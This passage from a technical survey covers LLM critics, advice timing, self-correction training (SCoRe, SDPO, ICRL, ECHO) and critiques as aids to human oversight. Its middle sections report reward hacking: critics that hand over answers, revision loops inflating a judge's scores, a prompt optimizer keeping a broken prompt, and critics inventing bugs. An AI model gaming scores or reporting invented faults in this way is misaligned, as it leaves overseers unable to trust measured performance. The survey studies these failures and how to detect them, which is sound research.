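| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

The trained critic more than doubled the success rate with supplied passages and on ALFWorld, and its critiques helped more than those from Kimi K3, a far larger model. With Wikipedia, the untrained critic produced more than half of the gain, and Kimi K3 did almost as well as the trained critic. A critic can also help an agent that has been trained on the task.

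Caddie suits tasks in which the agent still has to gather information. When trained with the same reward on self-contained mathematics problems, the critic learned to write out solutions for the agent to copy.

### Larger generators and new tasks

The MuSiQue critics also worked with models that had no part in their training:

| Generator | Supplied passages, alone | With Kimi K3's critiques | With trained critic | Wikipedia, alone | With trained critic |
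|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 28.44% | 36.00% | 41.63% | 19.94% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 41.13% | 55.94% | 26.69% | 27.50% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 30.19% | 51.00% | 20.06% | 26.25% |

With supplied passages, the 4-billion-parameter critic added 9 to 13 points to every generator's score. Kimi K3's own critiques lowered its score by 8 points. On Wikipedia, the two Qwen models gained less than a point, well within the margin of error.

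Qwen3-4B with its trained critic also scored higher than Kimi K3 alone, but this doesn't show that the pair is generally more capable. Kimi K3 scored below the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B on the same test, so the test's setup may have lowered its score. For example, the agent could use only 8,192 tokens of text, and its answer had to match a reference exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles.

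Transfer to other tasks was mixed. The Wikipedia critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate in simulated customer service from 50.31% to 58.12% for a shop and from 74.38% to 78.12% for an airline. It made almost no difference on DeepDive, a set of difficult web research questions, and the critic trained with supplied passages lowered the score there from 48.83% to 44.53%. DeepDive had 64 questions and the customer service tests had 60 tasks in total, so several of these changes could be due to chance.

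In some of the customer service cases, good advice prevented mistakes. One customer wanted a new delivery address and a different watch on the same order. The shop's system locks the address once the order's items change. After advice from an untrained critic, the agent changed the watch first and then could not update the address, a mistake that a comment after the attempt could have identified but not reversed. When the agent followed the trained critic's advice to change the address first, both changes went through.

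The most useful advice on DeepDive depended on the generator. Qwen3-4B tended to answer before it had enough evidence, and succeeded more often after advice to make a specific search. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after finding the answer, and benefited most from advice to stop and answer.

In one task, an agent had already found the paper title it was looking for. An untrained critic advised it to check a co-author's university, and the agent used the rest of its budget doing so without submitting a valid title. The trained critic advised it to submit the title it had found. More searching can therefore help a weak generator but hurt a strong one, which may explain part of the uneven transfer, since the critic was trained only on Qwen3-4B's behavior. The evidence is observational, though, because the agents chose when to request advice and different advice went to different tasks.

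### Choosing the moment

Advice from the same critic can help at one step and hurt at the next. Polezhaev and colleagues gave advice once, at a fixed step, on MuSiQue with supplied passages:

| Generator | No advice | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.56% | 22.12% | 17.75% | 30.88% | 33.69% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.44% | 36.44% | 35.44% | 41.50% | 36.38% |

For Qwen3-4B, moving the advice from step 3 to step 4 raised success by 13 points. With advice at step 3, the agent did worse than with no advice. The transcripts explain only some of these timing effects. In the airline task, for instance, advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent had sometimes already committed to that entry.

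Letting the agent decide when to ask for advice avoids choosing a step in advance, but agents often ask too rarely. Asawa and colleagues found that frontier models hardly ever called the advisor. Caddie's agents did ask, usually once, but their prompt described the critic as very important and urged them to consult it at least once. Even so, a fixed step sometimes worked better. On Wikipedia questions, with one critique allowed, Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.94% when the critique came at step 4 and 19.06% when the model chose when to ask.

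Another option is to train a separate controller that decides when to ask. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, did this with two frozen models, a cheap Gemini 3 Flash agent and a stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro advisor. Their controller, ARIA, is a table with 24 entries. Each entry combines the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. During training, the controller tries asking and not asking in each situation, and records

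task success − price × number of requests from that moment on, including any made at that moment

It then chooses whichever option has the higher average. On 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each run three times with at most four requests, the results were:

| Who decides when to ask | Requests per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no advice) | 0 | 18.0% |
| The agent system's own coordinating model | 0.41 | 29.3% |
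| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| Fixed rules: at the start, when stuck, before finishing | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| Trained controller | 2.78 | 48.0% |

The methods in the last three rows used similar amounts of advice, so the 20-point difference between chance and the controller comes mainly from when the advice was given. The coordinating model made few requests for advice, and 77% of them came in the final third of the task.

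When the agent asked for advice at every opportunity, with the same limit of four requests, it solved only 34.0%. It probably used up its requests early, whereas more than half of the controller's requests came just before the agent submitted its work. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the agent that asked at every opportunity solved 54.7% but made nearly twice as many requests as the controller. Good timing therefore matters most when advice is expensive. The advisor alone solved 62.0% but cost about twice as much as the agent with the controller.

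The best moments also depended on the task. In customer service, 82% of the controller's requests came in the middle of the conversation. The controller beat the fixed rules by 10 points there, but only tied them on a varied set of command-line tasks.

Other coding systems use more specific triggers. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, and waits a minimum number of steps between pieces of model-written advice. The system in *PAUSE* (2026) advises once, just before the agent first edits the source code, whether or not anything seems wrong. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses one trained component to decide whether to intervene and another to write the feedback.

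Even well-timed advice doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Ignoring relevant advice was the main cause of failure in 58% of the SWE-bench tasks that ARIA's agent failed. The problem was worst just before submission, when the controller requested advice most often. Gandhi and colleagues saw the same problem with one bug report, on which their advisor made 13 comments. The comments repeated that the agent was stuck and should look at the same function, and the agent stopped acting on them.

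## When the critic or the reviser games the score

Most critics described so far are rewarded according to the generator's score after it reads their comments. That score can rise even if the comments are no better at correcting errors. The critic may solve the task and put the answer in its comments, or the revisions may exploit the mistakes of a model acting as judge. A critic can also catch more real faults by reporting more faults overall, including some that don't exist.

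### Critics that hand over the answer

When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics, it began to write out solutions after a few hundred training steps, and the frozen generator followed them. The arithmetic of the reward explains why. In the problem about Jennifer's dogs, where the right answer is 20 hours, suppose that the trainer averages each critique's reward over several revisions:

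| Critique | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Divide by 60. The answer is 20 hours." | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| "Check which unit the question asks for." | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| "Check your work again." | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| "She has one dog. The answer is 10 hours." | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The generator still has to solve the problem when it gets the hint about units, and it sometimes gets the answer wrong. It only has to copy the full solution, so the full solution earns the maximum reward, and GRPO reinforces it five times as strongly as the hint. Training also makes the critic less likely to write wrong solutions, so it becomes a better solver. If the generator always copies, the critic's objective is to solve the task.

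Copying is easy in single-step mathematics because the problem statement contains all the information needed to solve the problem, and the solution fits in a critique. A critic that advises a search agent can't write down what the next search will find. But Polezhaev and colleagues warn that copying can still happen when the agent uses tools. In some of their customer service examples, the agent had already gathered the details, and the trained critic wrote out the complete command for the next action.

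A copied answer is still useful if it is right, but the critic could then have answered alone with less computation. A critic that only supplies answers will also have little to offer a generator that is better at the task. One check for copying is to have the trained critic solve the test problems alone. Suppose a generator solves 50 of 100 problems alone and 70 with the critic. If the critic alone solves 72, copying could explain the whole gain. If it solves only 40, copying could still explain much of the gain, because those 40 may include the problems the generator got wrong. The most informative figure is therefore the number of corrected problems the critic can solve alone.

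A high figure is not proof, since a critic that can solve a problem can probably also explain an error in it better. A more direct test is to remove final answers and worked solutions from the critiques and have the generator revise again. If the gain disappears, that suggests it came from copying. The edit may also remove legitimate advice, so the comparison should include critiques that lost a similar amount of other text. Whether critiques may contain solution material can matter a lot. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus helped the agent far more when its advice could include code.

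Testing the critic with a new generator is a useful check if that generator is stronger than the critic. A critic that gives away the correct solution will help any weaker generator that copies it, so gains with weak generators are little evidence that the critic gives real advice. Polezhaev and colleagues' search critic helped three larger models, which is better evidence, especially if the trained critic could answer few of the questions itself. Its accuracy should be measured after training, because training may have taught it to solve them.

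Developers can also penalize giveaways during training. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a Qwen tutor with 7 billion weights on conversations with a frozen Llama student about mathematics problems. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate after the conversation. The trainer subtracted a penalty if a judge found that the tutor had given away the solution or had not been helpful. A different model then counted the giveaways on 500 new problems:

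| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Penalty 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| Penalty 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The smallest penalty removed most of the giveaways and lowered the gain by about 5 points, so most of the gain did not depend on them. With the largest penalty, the student still improved almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor. A penalty of 1.25 did better than 1.0 on both measures, though, so the results probably vary a good deal between runs.

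If a rule only forbids stating the answer, a tutor could follow it and still do everything except the last addition for the student. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) therefore counts making the remaining work trivial as a giveaway. The method also gives the tutor a fixed penalty for any false statement.

Critiques selected by outcome alone can also be vague or irrelevant, so Jin and colleagues have a model check that each one is relevant and useful as well.

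### Revising to please a judge

A model that judges essays only approximates human judgment, and repeated revision can exploit the places where the approximation is poor. Researchers call this reward hacking. The term usually refers to training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports it in a loop of frozen models.

The researchers started from 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge, with different prompts. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, and the author revised it. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations for each starting essay and 92 series in total. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4. They also hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities and had three score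 each essay using the judge's rubric. No annotator saw two essays from the same series.

The scores GPT-3.5 gave as judge rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed level. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge was again too generous, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The judge's scores seem to have diverged from human scores more because the judge shared a conversation with the author than because both were the same model. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared model gave them the same weaknesses, but this can't fully explain the gap, because another copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without the conversation stayed close to the human scores. The gap was clear when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and was no longer statistically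 significant when the numbers differed. A judge given only the current essay is therefore an easy way to check the judge inside the loop.

Those failures involved models from 2023, but similar ones have appeared since. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47%, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When the judge could choose among 16, it accepted about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed. This happened without any training, because more candidates gave the judge more chances to find a wrong program that looked right.

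Zhou also trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was this low because the experiment deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning. The difference between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

gap = (1 − a)w − a(1 − h)

where a is accuracy, w is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and h is the share of right answers that it accepts. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a judge has much less room to be fooled when most answers are right. When the model could reason before answering, the gap was about 9 to 13 points.

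Adding judges from other companies did not solve the problem. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which all had to agree, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. Making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one under review did work. On 128 problems, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told the judge to recompute.

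The remedy requires a judge that can solve the task. In the programming experiment, it helped a judge with 8 billion weights but widened the smallest judge's gap, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. In the mathematics experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems, so a user could have used its answers instead of the generator's. Essays have no single answer for a judge to write down first.

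Reward hacking can last longer in prompt optimization, where one bad instruction affects every later task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the scoring program recorded a default of 3 out of 5 every time. The default happened to be closer to the reference average than the judge's real ratings were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) discusses another case, in which a new prompt imitated the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

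Wahi now has fixed rules that the judge cannot overrule, test cases that the optimizer never sees, and a few planted cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The reported failures come from one developer's systems, with at most 100 examples per test and one run of each, so they don't show how common such failures are. For code, *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study that does give a frequency, and it shows that scores from running code can also mislead. Agents repeatedly optimized programs using feedback from running them, and 73.8% of the optimizations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another improved the proxy measure without improving the real task.

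As with stopping rules, the final score should come from outside the loop, for example from hidden tests or blind human ratings. If the final answer beats the first one only on the score from the loop's own judge, the extra rounds are not helping.

### Real bugs and invented ones

In most of the methods above, the critic writes for a generator. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) instead describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to help people find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, recorded what they had changed, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used PPO to train the critic to score well on the reward model. The ratings had some basis in fact, because the contractors knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should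 mention.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The model also caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it reported far more false or trivial problems than people did.

These results are connected, because a critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made the trade adjustable. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

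reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus results in longer critiques, which identify more real problems but also include more invented ones. The researchers did not know which bonus setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required repeating the training at each setting.

People who worked with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people alone. For the same number of false claims, the teams found more problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. The contractors mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own, which explains why they improved its accuracy but not its coverage. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with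 GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for only 6% of the answers first called flawless. The comparison probably overstates the critic's contribution, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because the critique was persuasive.

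Both main test sets contained only code with known bugs, but false alarms matter most when bugs are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third are right. A developer therefore has to test a critic on a realistic mix of correct and faulty work. In an automatic loop, invented faults raise the break rate, because a generator may act on a comment that a person would delete.

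Current code reviewers still trade precision for recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) measures recall, the share of known issues a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its comments that match a known issue. Two configurations of Claude Code had 23–29% recall but only 7–8% precision, so a developer would read about 13 comments for each one that matched a known issue. The paper's own system, which uses a separate step to delete comments that the code change directly contradicts, had 25–38% precision but 12–20% recall. Some unmatched comments may be good suggestions that are missing from the list of known issues. *CR-Bench* (2026) counts such suggestions separately from noise, meaning comments that are wrong, irrelevant or insignificant.

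Critics and people also miss different bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested reviewers on a set of bugs, exactly half of which human reviewers had caught before the code was merged. Claude Opus 5's five main findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the model would cover about 82% of all the bugs if people accepted every correct finding.

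### Critiques as an aid to human oversight

A reader can only trust or ignore a score of 4 out of 10, but can check a comment about a particular line by looking at that line, and reject the comment if it is wrong. This becomes more valuable as models produce more work than people can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a second-hand summary, reports that developers change their code after 52.7% of the comments. These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but not that the comments are true, and Trębacz lists over-reliance as a risk.

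Detail, confidence and fluent reasoning can make a critique persuasive even when the fault it describes isn't real. Training a critic on human ratings can strengthen those features if the raters can't check its claims. OpenAI's inserted bugs partly guarded against this. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without them, raters agreed with one another less and the critics were much worse.

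People also have trouble recognizing when a model is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but when it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

Researching a model's answers doesn't always help people judge them. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), people who checked GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In another, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed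 an earlier, more optimistic study and found that its participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

A single detailed critique may also make reviewers' ratings too similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* describes a small trial with a paper whose original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who read the same AI critique of the paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique's choice of issues may have anchored their opinions, but with only four readers, the difference could also be due to chance.

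How a system presents its help affects how much people rely on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people a fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. For code, the equivalent of showing evidence is a critique that names an input on which the program fails, because the reader can check it by running the program.

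## Training the generator itself to correct its errors

A frozen generator keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, so it needs a critique, a note or a reviewer every time. A developer who controls the weights can instead train the generator to correct itself. Early attempts to do this by showing it examples of good corrections mostly failed.

### Why imitating corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind studied self-correction using Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 problems from MATH. The model answered each problem, received a prompt saying that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The prompt was the same whether or not the first answer was right, so this was intrinsic self-correction.

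They made two sets of training examples from the model's own output. One contained the cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, much as Welleck and colleagues did for their corrector. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last row of the table is their own method, SCoRe, and the fix and break rates follow from the published shares:

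| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

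A model trained only on successful corrections changed even more of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding right answers to the training examples fixed this, but the model then corrected fewer errors, or none.

Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, and the trained model makes different ones. As training on paired answers went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model and worse at correcting its own. This happened with code, too. After training on paired programs, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs by an older model, PaLM 2, almost as many as SCoRe (60.6%). But when it revised its own HumanEval programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

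The other cause is that the model learns not to change its answer. Models trained on either set of examples often repeated their first answer unchanged, whereas the untrained model sometimes rewrote most of its first answer.

### Rewarding the improvement

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But the model can still learn to repeat its first answer. On the training problems, it can earn full reward either by correcting a bad first answer or by giving a good one and leaving it unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the gap between them did not grow.

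SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for a right second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can then raise its reward only by making better corrections. In the second stage, both attempts earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is preferably greater than 1. With α = 2, the rewards are:

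| First → second attempt | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |

Without the bonus, fixing an answer and breaking one get the same total reward. With it, a fix gets more reward than two right answers, which could train the model to get its first attempt wrong so that it can fix it. There is no sign of this on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus. The second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus, and 2.2 without the first stage.

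In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It correctly calculated 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder when divided by 7, and got 24 and then the right answer, 3.

The paper's best-known figure, a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, is the difference between SCoRe's 4.4-point rise on the second attempt and the untrained model's 11.2-point fall. On the 500 problems, SCoRe's second attempt corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8%. SCoRe's final score was 2.6 points higher but required writing every answer twice. The second attempt helped more on HumanEval, where it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

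Using half of the sampling budget for correction also worked better than using all of it for independent solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions gained 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions, correcting each one once and then voting gained 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so later rounds may help less.

Later work also rewards the change between the first and second answers. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models on scientific questions, sets a separate reward for each of the four transitions in the table above. Before training, a second pass raised accuracy from 45.29% to 45.40%. After training with the weighted rewards, it raised accuracy from 46.57% to 53.00%. If the penalty for staying wrong was too small, the model had little reason to change a wrong answer, and if it was too large, the model changed answers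 without enough evidence.

### What one pass-or-fail number can teach

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses GRPO or a similar method to reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of tests or a comparison with the answer key. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not train correction separately. It works well when the model already succeeds some of the time.

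A pass-or-fail reward gives very little information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. *ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) gives the example of a document-reading agent that crops the wrong part of an image, gets nothing back from the text reader, and answers incorrectly. A reward of zero does not show that the crop was the mistake, or that a slightly larger crop would have worked. Recordings of successful runs don't help much either, because they seldom include a recovery from an error.

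Zhang and Shou create the missing examples by altering a correct action, for instance by shifting the crop, and executing it to get a real failure. GPT-4o then writes a reflection that names the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it. The agent learns to write this reflection and the corrected action, first by imitation and then by a form of GRPO that slightly penalizes long reflections.

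GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail, since none of them is better than the average. If a model solves a problem with probability q, a group of eight attempts all fail with probability

(1 − q)⁸

This happens to 43% of groups at q = 10%, 92% at 1%, and more than 99% at 0.1%. The hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn, therefore contribute almost nothing. As the model improves, the easiest problems also stop contributing, because it always solves them.

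*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the model, and training longer would not have helped. In another run, with a model of 32 billion weights, 70% of steps showed no reward, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining groups, which Verma discovered only after nearly stopping the run. It is more useful to track the share of groups whose attempts all earned the same reward. Easier problems or partial credit can lower this share, although partial credit also gives the model more ways to raise its score without solving the task.

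### Learning from the error message

A failed program usually produces more information than a reward of zero, which may include an error message, the line that crashed and the input that caused the crash. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use this text to train the model with a method called SDPO. The method relies on the model often being better at predicting what to write when the error message is in its input.

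SDPO uses one model in two roles. The student answers the problem. The teacher is the same model, or a slightly older copy, with the feedback added to its input. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It reads the student's answer token by token and computes how probable each token would have been if the feedback had been available from the start. If f is the feedback, each possible token gets the advantage

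A = log [ π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(token | x, earlier tokens) ]

Training moves each token's probability in the same direction that the feedback moved it, so the student learns to write what the teacher would have written, but without seeing the feedback.

In the paper's example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1. Its advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The function's name is unrelated to the feedback, so its probability hardly changes and its advantage is close to zero. GRPO would have penalized every token in the function equally, or changed nothing if the other attempts had also failed.

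The main test used Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where its initial accuracy was 27.9%. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. Half of each problem's tests supplied the training feedback, and the full set determined the score. Because training and scoring used the same problems, the result is a fair comparison of how well the two methods learn from those problems, but it does not measure skill on new ones. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 (40.5%) is uninformative for the same reason, since Claude did not receive this training on the problems.

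Hübotter and colleagues did use separate test questions for science and tool use. These tasks had no written feedback, so they gave the teacher a successful attempt from the same group instead. Average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. About two thirds of that difference came from OLMo 3 on chemistry, where accuracy was 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and subject. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, and contained fewer repeated calculations and remarks such as "wait".

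The student's score depends heavily on what information the teacher receives. After 60 training steps on the programming problems, the student scored 39.9% when the teacher received only the error messages, 42.6% when it received only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when it received both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's input lowered the score to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to stay close to that attempt.

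SDPO also depends on how well the model already uses feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion weights. The teacher must not change too quickly. When it followed every update to the student, training eventually broke down and accuracy never passed 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher fixed at the start and about 50% with one that changed slowly. Misleading feedback would presumably train the model to make the wrong correction.

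### Keeping the benefit when the critique is gone

Another approach is to let the model retry a task with a critique, then train it on the successful retry. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model attempts a task, writes a self-reflection, tries again, and then learns to produce the better attempt from the task alone. However, the model wrote the retry with help. If the critique included "divide by 60", the token "60" was almost certain, and rewarding that token may teach the model only to follow critiques well.

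Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, correct for this. One model acts as both solver and critic, with different prompts. If an attempt fails, the critic writes a critique and the solver tries again. The critic earns 1 if the retry succeeds, and otherwise earns any improvement in the score. The trainer then deletes the critique from the solver's input and gives each token of the retry a weight:

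w = π(token | problem) / π(token | problem, critique)

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.60 with the critique and 0.54 without it. Its weight is 0.9, so the solver learns from it almost fully. A token with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.02 gets a weight of 0.025 and has almost no effect. A cap keeps very large weights from destabilizing training. The trainer also computes advantages separately for the two roles, because scores for critiques are not comparable with scores for attempts.

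The solver worked without critiques in the main tests, which covered ALFWorld, WebShop and four sets of questions that require several searches:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) is an earlier method that also trains on attempts guided by critiques, but it does not train a critic. It achieves most of ICRL's gain over GRPO, and ICRL adds another 1.1 to 2.0 points. In a separate test, removing the token weights lowered ICRL's average from 69.8 to 67.8.

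The trained model still benefited from critiques. On ALFWorld, it succeeded on 90.5% of tasks alone and 95.0% when it could retry with its own critiques, which averaged 57 tokens. Critiques from an untrained Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights averaged 527 tokens and raised success to 94.5%. On WebShop, the trained model succeeded on 76.0% of tasks alone, 78.5% with its own critiques, and 80.0% with the larger model's.

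The token weights also limit what ICRL can teach. In *SE-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs with the documentation for a set of functions in its input, and the trainer removed the documentation before updating the model's weights. The functions had random names, so no model could guess them. Supervised training on the successful programs worked, but reinforcement learning scored zero. The experiment left out a token weight like ICRL's because it would have been practically zero for those names. ICRL therefore seems better suited to strengthening methods that the model can already partly use than to teaching it new facts.

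Training on the corrected actions may not be necessary. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) fine-tunes a model only on the model's own written accounts of its past attempts, to test whether learning to explain those attempts improves its later actions.

### Critics that go stale

A critic that helps an agent early in training may be of little use once the agent has improved. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, call this critic staleness. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose an agent's failures early, midway and late in training, and found that the common causes changed. On WebShop, the agent at first had trouble simply operating the site, and later made subtler planning errors.

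ECHO updates the critic and the generator together. The generator makes one attempt, the critic writes eight critiques of it, and the generator makes one new attempt for each critique. GRPO then trains the generator on the scores of the new attempts and the critic on their improvement over the first attempt. Unlike ICRL, ECHO keeps the critique in the generator's input during the update.

The critic's reward for moving the score from s₀ to s₁ is

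log [ (1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁) ]

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, and one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, so the critic is rewarded more for finding the last small faults. As with Critique-RL's rewards, though, GRPO cancels much of this difference, because all eight critiques concern the same attempt. The remaining difference affects training only if the new attempts get at least three different scores. Even so, replacing this reward with the plain difference in scores lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

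ECHO did better than GRPO on all four tasks, and a frozen critic took away the whole average gain:

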